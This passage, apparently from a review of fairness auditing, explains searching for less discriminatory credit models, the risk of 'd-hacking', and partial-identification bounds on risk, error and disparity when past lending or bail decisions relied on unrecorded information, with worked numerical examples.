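Dai and colleagues measured how much disparity can be removed by tolerating a small loss of accuracy. They started with the most accurate yes-or-no predictions they could estimate, then changed predictions where the loss of accuracy was smallest. If an applicant has a 52% chance of repaying, predicting default instead of repayment lowers the chance of being right from 52% to 48%. For an applicant with a 95% chance, it falls from 95% to 5%. Among 1,000 applicants, a tolerance of half a percentage point allows a loss of five expected correct predictions, which is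 enough to change 125 predictions for applicants like the first but only five for applicants like the second.

They tested this on three standard data sets. In German Credit and in Heritage Health, a set of medical records, they could remove the whole gap in positive predictions between two groups while losing less than half a percentage point of accuracy. In Adult, which has census data on income, removing the gap lowered accuracy by slightly more than two points. Models picked at random from the same sets were usually far less fair. In German Credit, choosing the fairest of 40 random models would cut the gap by about 46% at a tolerance of two points, but random selection did little in the health data when all possible sets of predictions were allowed.

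These results support a deliberate search, but they are closer to an upper limit than to what a company should expect. The method could change any individual's prediction without fitting all the changes into one formula, and it used group membership to decide which predictions to change. Dai and colleagues say their theoretical setup does not match how companies would search in practice. They also note that legal scholars disagree about whether a company may use protected characteristics in this way. The dispute over New Jersey's rule involves a similar question.

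### Does a fairer model stay fairer?

Someone who searches through many models can find one whose disparity is small only by chance in the data at hand. Black, Gillis and Hall (2024), in *D-Hacking*, compare this to trying many analyses until one gives a significant result. They used Fairlearn to train four kinds of model to reduce the gap between men and women in the rate of positive predictions, and repeated this on ten random splits of each data set. For mortgage applications in Boston, logistic regression had the largest average gap, at 20.1%, while the other three averaged between 9.0% and 10.6%. Yet in one split logistic regression had the smallest gap of the four, at 6.7%, so a company that reported only that split could present the method with the largest average gap as the best.

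Moving a model to a new population also widened the gap. When Black and colleagues trained models in one part of Boston and tested them in another, the gap for logistic regression rose from 8.7% to 30.6%. They ran the same kind of test on census income data, and the gap grew for all four kinds of model in both data sets, though it remained small for some models.

Reductions in disparity from FaiRS can also fail to carry over to new cases. In the Australian lending experiment, the version trained only on funded loans had a smaller disparity than its benchmark on the training data but a larger one on the test data. Coston and colleagues attribute this to generalization error.

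The COMPAS audit is better protected against this error, because the researchers measured its gaps on defendants they had kept out of training, and most of the improvements over COMPAS are many times their standard errors. But the audit used one random split of data from one county, so it doesn't test how the alternative models would perform elsewhere or in later years. Black and colleagues recommend that developers register their fairness tests in advance and document every analysis they run. An auditor using FaiRS could follow this advice by fixing the model class, disparity measure and loss tolerance before the search, then reporting results across many splits and, where possible, in a second location.

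## What can an audit conclude if past decisions used unrecorded information?

If loan officers reject applicants after phone calls that nobody records, a model fitted to the outcomes of funded loans may give the wrong risk for unfunded applicants. No correction based on recorded features will fix this. Rambachan and colleagues therefore calculate every value of the risk, error or disparity that is consistent with the data and a stated limit on how much unfunded applicants could differ from funded ones. Economists call this *partial identification*.

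### How missing outcomes become a range

Take everyone with the same recorded features x. Let μ₁(x) be the probability of the outcome among the selected people, μ₀(x) the probability among the unselected, and π₀(x) the unselected share. The risk for the whole group is a weighted average:

μ*(x) = (1 − π₀(x)) × μ₁(x) + π₀(x) × μ₀(x).

The *confounding function*, δ(x) = μ₀(x) − μ₁(x), is the difference in risk between unselected and selected people. Replacing μ₀(x) with μ₁(x) + δ(x) gives

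μ*(x) = μ₁(x) + π₀(x) × δ(x).

The auditor can estimate μ₁(x) and π₀(x) from the data, so δ(x) is the only unknown. For the 1,000 applicants with identical records, of whom the bank funded 400 and saw 10% default, the risk is 0.10 + 0.6δ. Under selection on observables, δ is zero and the risk is 10%. Without any assumption, anywhere from none to all of the 600 unfunded applicants might have defaulted, so δ lies between −0.10 and 0.90 and the risk between 4% and 64%. That range is 60 points wide because 60% of the outcomes are missing. If the auditor assumes that unfunded applicants are one to two times as likely to default as funded ones, δ lies between 0 and 0.10 and the risk between 10% and 16%.

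### Where the limits come from

The simplest limit is the one just used, a ratio between the two groups' risks. Rambachan and colleagues write it as Γ (gamma), with a lower and an upper value. Lenders and researchers already make similar rough adjustments when they scale up the default rate of funded loans to guess the rate among rejected applicants. Applying the ratio separately to each type of applicant allows a larger difference where the observed risk is higher. The adjusted risk must be capped at 100%, since doubling a 60% default rate would give 120%.

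Instead of guessing the ratio, an auditor can use a *proxy outcome*, a related outcome recorded for everyone, such as default on a credit card. The auditor assumes that the proxy matches the true outcome as often among unselected people as among selected ones. Suppose that card and loan outcomes match for 90% of the funded applicants, and that 48 of the 600 unfunded applicants defaulted on a card. The two outcomes should then differ for 60 of the 600. At one extreme, all 48 card defaulters would have repaid the loan and 12 others would have defaulted on it. At the other, all 48 would have defaulted on the loan, along with 60 others. Adding the 40 known defaults puts the default risk for all 1,000 applicants between 5.2% and 14.8%. The assumption may fail if the people a bank rejects use their cards differently, and the auditor can't tell from the data whether they do.

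Where courts assign cases to judges at random, an audit has another source of limits, because each judge receives defendants with about the same underlying risk, including any risk that is not on record. If one judge releases 90% of defendants, and 18% of all those assigned are released and reoffend, the risk is between 18% and 28%. The lower figure assumes that none of the detained 10% would have reoffended, and the upper figure assumes that all of them would have. This range also applies to other judges' defendants with the same recorded features. If a second judge releases 85%, and 12% of all those assigned are released and reoffend, the range is 12% to 27%. Combining the two ranges puts the risk between 18% and 27%. The width of each judge's range equals the share of defendants the judge detains, so more lenient judges give narrower ranges.

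The judge must affect reoffending only through the decision to release. If some judges also order closer supervision, their released defendants are not comparable with the others. Taking the highest minimum and the lowest maximum across judges also complicates the statistics, so Rambachan and colleagues suggest a smooth approximation. Their formulas make the range slightly too narrow, by up to 2.3 percentage points at each end with ten judges and a smoothing parameter of 100.

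### Why limit outcomes rather than decisions?

Many older methods limit how strongly unrecorded information could have influenced selection. Under the *marginal sensitivity model*, for instance, the analyst limits how far the odds of selection among people who would default can differ from the odds among everyone with the same recorded features. Rambachan and colleagues argue that such limits are hard to judge when people made the selection decisions. A funded loan also requires both an offer from the bank and acceptance by the applicant, and a researcher who understands how the bank makes offers may know little about why applicants accept them. A credit analyst is more likely to have a view on how much riskier unfunded applicants are than funded ones.

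They also show how to translate the older limits into theirs. If the marginal sensitivity model allows the odds to differ by a factor of 2, the default rate of unselected people must be between half and twice that of selected people. The translation can lose information, because the older model also limits the repayment rate in the same way. If 40% of a selected group repays, at least 20% of the unselected group must repay, so at most 80% can default. The limit on default rates alone would allow 100% to default, since twice the selected group's 60% default rate is more than 100%.

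### From risk to accuracy

A range for risk gives a range for average squared error. If a model gives a person the score s, the expected squared error is s² + (1 − 2s) × μ*(x). For the 1,000 applicants and a score of 0.15, this is 0.0225 + 0.7 × the risk, so a risk between 10% and 16% means an error between 0.0925 and 0.1345. For scores above 0.5, a higher risk means a lower error.

The true positive rate, the share of defaulters whom a model flags as high-risk, is harder to bound. Suppose a model flags a second pool of 1,000 applicants but not the first. The bank funded 400 people in each pool, and 20% of those funded in the second defaulted. With a ratio between one and two, the unflagged pool contains 100 to 160 people who would default and the flagged pool contains 200 to 320. The rate is 67% if both pools are at their minimum (200 of 300) or both are at their maximum (320 of 480). It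 is lowest, at 56% (200 of 360), if the flagged pool is at its minimum and the unflagged pool is at its maximum. It is highest, at 76% (320 of 420), if the flagged pool is at its maximum and the unflagged pool is at its minimum.

The unknown number of defaulters appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so the auditor can't simply insert the highest or lowest risk everywhere. With many types of applicant, a change of variables turns the problem into a linear program, which a computer can solve quickly. False positive rates work the same way. To bound the disparity between two groups in either rate, Rambachan and colleagues subtract one group's minimum from the other's maximum for the upper bound, and its maximum from the other's minimum for the lower bound. This can make the range wider than necessary. Coston and colleagues pointed out in a 2022 workshop summary of the method that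 an auditor needs only the past records and the model's scores, not its code.

### Estimating the range from data

In practice, μ₁(x) and π₀(x) are themselves estimates, and errors in them shift the range. The procedure for bounding individual risk has three steps:

1. Split the data at random. On the first part, fit an outcome model and a model of the probability of selection.
2. On the second part, calculate a *pseudo-outcome* for each person. This is the estimated bound plus a correction based on how far the outcome model missed for selected people.
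3. Regress the pseudo-outcomes on the recorded features, using almost any standard method.

Suppose the outcome model predicts a default rate of 8% for all 1,000 applicants, but 10% of the funded ones defaulted. With an upper ratio of 2, the uncorrected upper bound would be 0.08 × 1.6 = 12.8%, which is 3.2 percentage points too low. The procedure gives each unfunded applicant a pseudo-outcome of 2 × 0.08 = 0.16. For each funded applicant, it adds four times the prediction error to 0.08, because the errors on those 400 loans are used to correct the estimate for all 1,000 applicants.

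| Applicants | Number | Pseudo-outcome | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfunded | 600 | 0.16 | 96.0 |
| Funded and repaid | 360 | −0.24 | −86.4 |
| Funded and defaulted | 40 | 3.76 | 150.4 |

The total is 160, so the average is 16%, which is the correct bound. Individual pseudo-outcomes can be below 0 or above 1 because only their averages matter. The correction removes all the bias here because the selection probability is right. If both models are somewhat wrong, the remaining bias depends on the product of their errors, as with Ulichney and Coston's estimator. Splitting the data keeps the first-stage models from being tested on the cases used to fit them.

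Rambachan and colleagues compared this estimator with an ideal one that uses the true probabilities, and with a simple plug-in that neither splits the data nor corrects the predictions. In simulations with 5,000 people and 500 recorded features, their estimator's error was 1.9% higher than the ideal estimator's, and the plug-in's was 18.4% higher. With 1,000 people, the plug-in was competitive, so their estimator's advantage appears mainly in larger samples. The simulated confounding always stayed within the assumed limits, so the simulations tested the estimator but not the choice of limits.

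### Changing who gets a loan

The researchers then applied the method to 372,346 personal loan applications to the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, from the same two years as those in the 2021 experiment. The bank funded about a third of them, and again 2.0% of the funded loans defaulted within five months. This time they used real funding decisions and real defaults. The figures below come from the May 2024 version of the paper, which they have since revised.

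They first built a benchmark score that predicts default among funded applications, and a "robust" score equal to the upper bound on risk, assuming unfunded applicants are one to two times as likely to default as funded ones. If the bank funded only the least risky third of applications, switching scores would change the decision on 10.1% of all applications. Of the applications in the fifth decile of the benchmark's risk ranking, 18.7% moved into the bottom three or top three deciles of the robust ranking.

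The ranking changes because the upper bound depends on how often the bank funded similar people. At a ratio of 2, the bound equals the risk among funded applicants multiplied by one plus the unfunded share. For example, if two types of applicant both default on 10% of funded loans, but the bank funded 80% of the first type and 20% of the second, their upper bounds are 12% and 18%. The robust score therefore tends to assign higher risk to people whom the bank rarely funded, whether or not they are riskier, so the flipped decisions may not be corrections.

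Using the upper bound is cautious from the lender's point of view. Rambachan and colleagues derive a more general rule for a decision maker who wants the best worst-case result. Under this rule, the decision maker compares a weighted average of the upper and lower bounds with a cutoff, using weights that depend on what they value. Suppose the cutoff is 12.5% and an applicant's risk lies between 10% and 16%. Someone who counts only gains and losses on the loans made would use the upper bound and refuse the applicant, while someone who counts only the consequences of refusals would use the lower bound and approve.

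### Accuracy and income

In a second exercise, the researchers trained a random forest on funded applications and evaluated it on separate data. They again assumed that unfunded applicants were at least as risky as comparable funded ones, and varied Γ, the upper limit on the ratio.

| Measure | No unobserved confounding (Γ = 1) | With unobserved confounding |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.143 | 0.138 to 0.182 (Γ = 2) |
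| AUC | 0.637 | 0.575 to 0.705 (Γ = 1.5) |

At a ratio of 1.5, the AUC, which measures how well the score ranks applicants, could be as low as 0.575, not much better than guessing.

With no unobserved confounding, the mean squared error was 0.169 for applications below the median income, 24% higher than the 0.136 for those above it. As Γ rose, the range of possible errors for each group widened, and the two ranges met at Γ = 1.69. This is the *breakdown level* for the conclusion that the score has a larger error for lower-income applicants. Below it, the conclusion holds for every set of missing outcomes within the limits. Above it, equal error is possible but not established.

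According to Rambachan and colleagues, anyone who wants to rule out the disparity must argue that unfunded applications would have defaulted at least 1.69 times as often as comparable funded ones. A ratio that high is not sufficient, however. For most scores below 0.5, extra defaults raise the error, so the two groups' error ranges meet only if the ratio is near 1.69 for higher-income applicants and near 1 for lower-income ones. If it were 1.69 for both groups, both errors would rise and the gap would probably remain.

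The assumption that unfunded applicants are never safer may be wrong, because people who decline a loan for a better offer elsewhere may well be safer than those who accept. Allowing for this would lower the minimum error in the lower-income group, so the breakdown could occur at a smaller Γ.

AUC was almost the same for the two income groups, at 0.616 below the median income and 0.603 above it, and at a Γ of 1.25 the two ranges nearly coincided. Squared error depends on how common defaults are, so it can differ between groups even when AUC barely does. A model that predicted every applicant's exact probability of default would still have an error of about 0.020 in a group where everyone had a 2% risk, and 0.038 where everyone had a 4% risk. A larger error for lower-income applicants therefore doesn't show that the score ranks them less well.

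### Why is the error so large?

If 2% of funded loans default, a model that predicts 2% for every borrower has a mean squared error of about 0.02. The benchmark's error was seven times that, and the researchers do not explain why in their account of the lending study. The lower bound on its error fell from 0.143 to 0.138 as Γ rose to 2, even though the assumptions allowed only extra defaults. Extra defaults reduce the error only for people with scores above 0.5, so unless the drop is an estimation error, the model must have scored some applicants that high. This could happen if the researchers trained the model on a sample with a larger share of defaults, as analysts often do when defaults are rare, but they do not mention doing so.

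If the scores are inflated, part of the income gap may arise because lower-income applicants' scores are inflated more. Inflation does not affect the AUC if the ranking stays the same. The squared errors are thus better evidence of how much conclusions depend on Γ than of how wrong the score is for a typical applicant.

The study also treats the error across all applications as equal to the error among funded ones when there is no unobserved confounding. The two can still differ, because the funded pool has a different mix of recorded features. About half of all applications fall on each side of the median income, so the error across all applications should be about 0.153, the average of the two groups' errors. The reported 0.143 would require roughly four-fifths of the applications behind it to come from the higher-income group, which suggests that it describes funded applications, not all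 applications.

### Comparing two models

An institution often wants to know whether a new model would improve on its current decisions. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding*, show that bounding the performance of each separately and then subtracting can exaggerate the uncertainty about the difference. If the model and the current policy would both refuse an applicant, the missing outcome affects both equally and cancels out.

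Suppose a bank funds 400 of 1,000 applicants, and a new model would fund the same 400 plus another 100. A decision is correct if it funds someone who would repay or refuses someone who would default. If 360 of the 400 loans were repaid and the auditor assumes nothing about the other 600 applicants, each policy's accuracy lies between 36% and 96%. The policies disagree about only 100 people, so the new model's accuracy minus the bank's must lie between −10 and +10 points, whereas subtracting the two separate ranges would give −60 to +60. If the auditor can also argue that 10% to 20% of those 100 people would default, the new model is more accurate by 6 to 8 points.

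The method of Guerdan and colleagues works with several kinds of limit, including those from randomly assigned judges. Its benefit depends on the measure. Cancellation does not help with the share of selected people who have the outcome, because people whom both policies reject are not part of that calculation.

The same idea applies to a search for fairer models. If two models give a person the scores f and g, the difference in expected squared error is f² − g² − 2(f − g) × μ*(x), so the missing outcomes matter only where the scores differ. Suppose the benchmark gives the 1,000 applicants a score of 0.10 and an alternative gives them 0.14. The alternative's error is higher by 0.0016 if the true risk is 10%, but lower by 0.0032 if it is 16%. Whether the alternative belongs to the set of good models may therefore depend on the missing outcomes. A cautious auditor could require it to stay within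 the loss tolerance for every value the limits allow, though fewer models would then qualify.

Liu and colleagues' work on algorithmic frontiers, which requires both algorithms to have the same missing outcomes, is close to this combined problem. In *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness*, Donnelly, Katta and colleagues (2026) also combine unobserved confounding with the Rashomon effect, but they study how important each variable is for prediction. That importance depends on both the model an analyst chooses and which variables are missing from the data.
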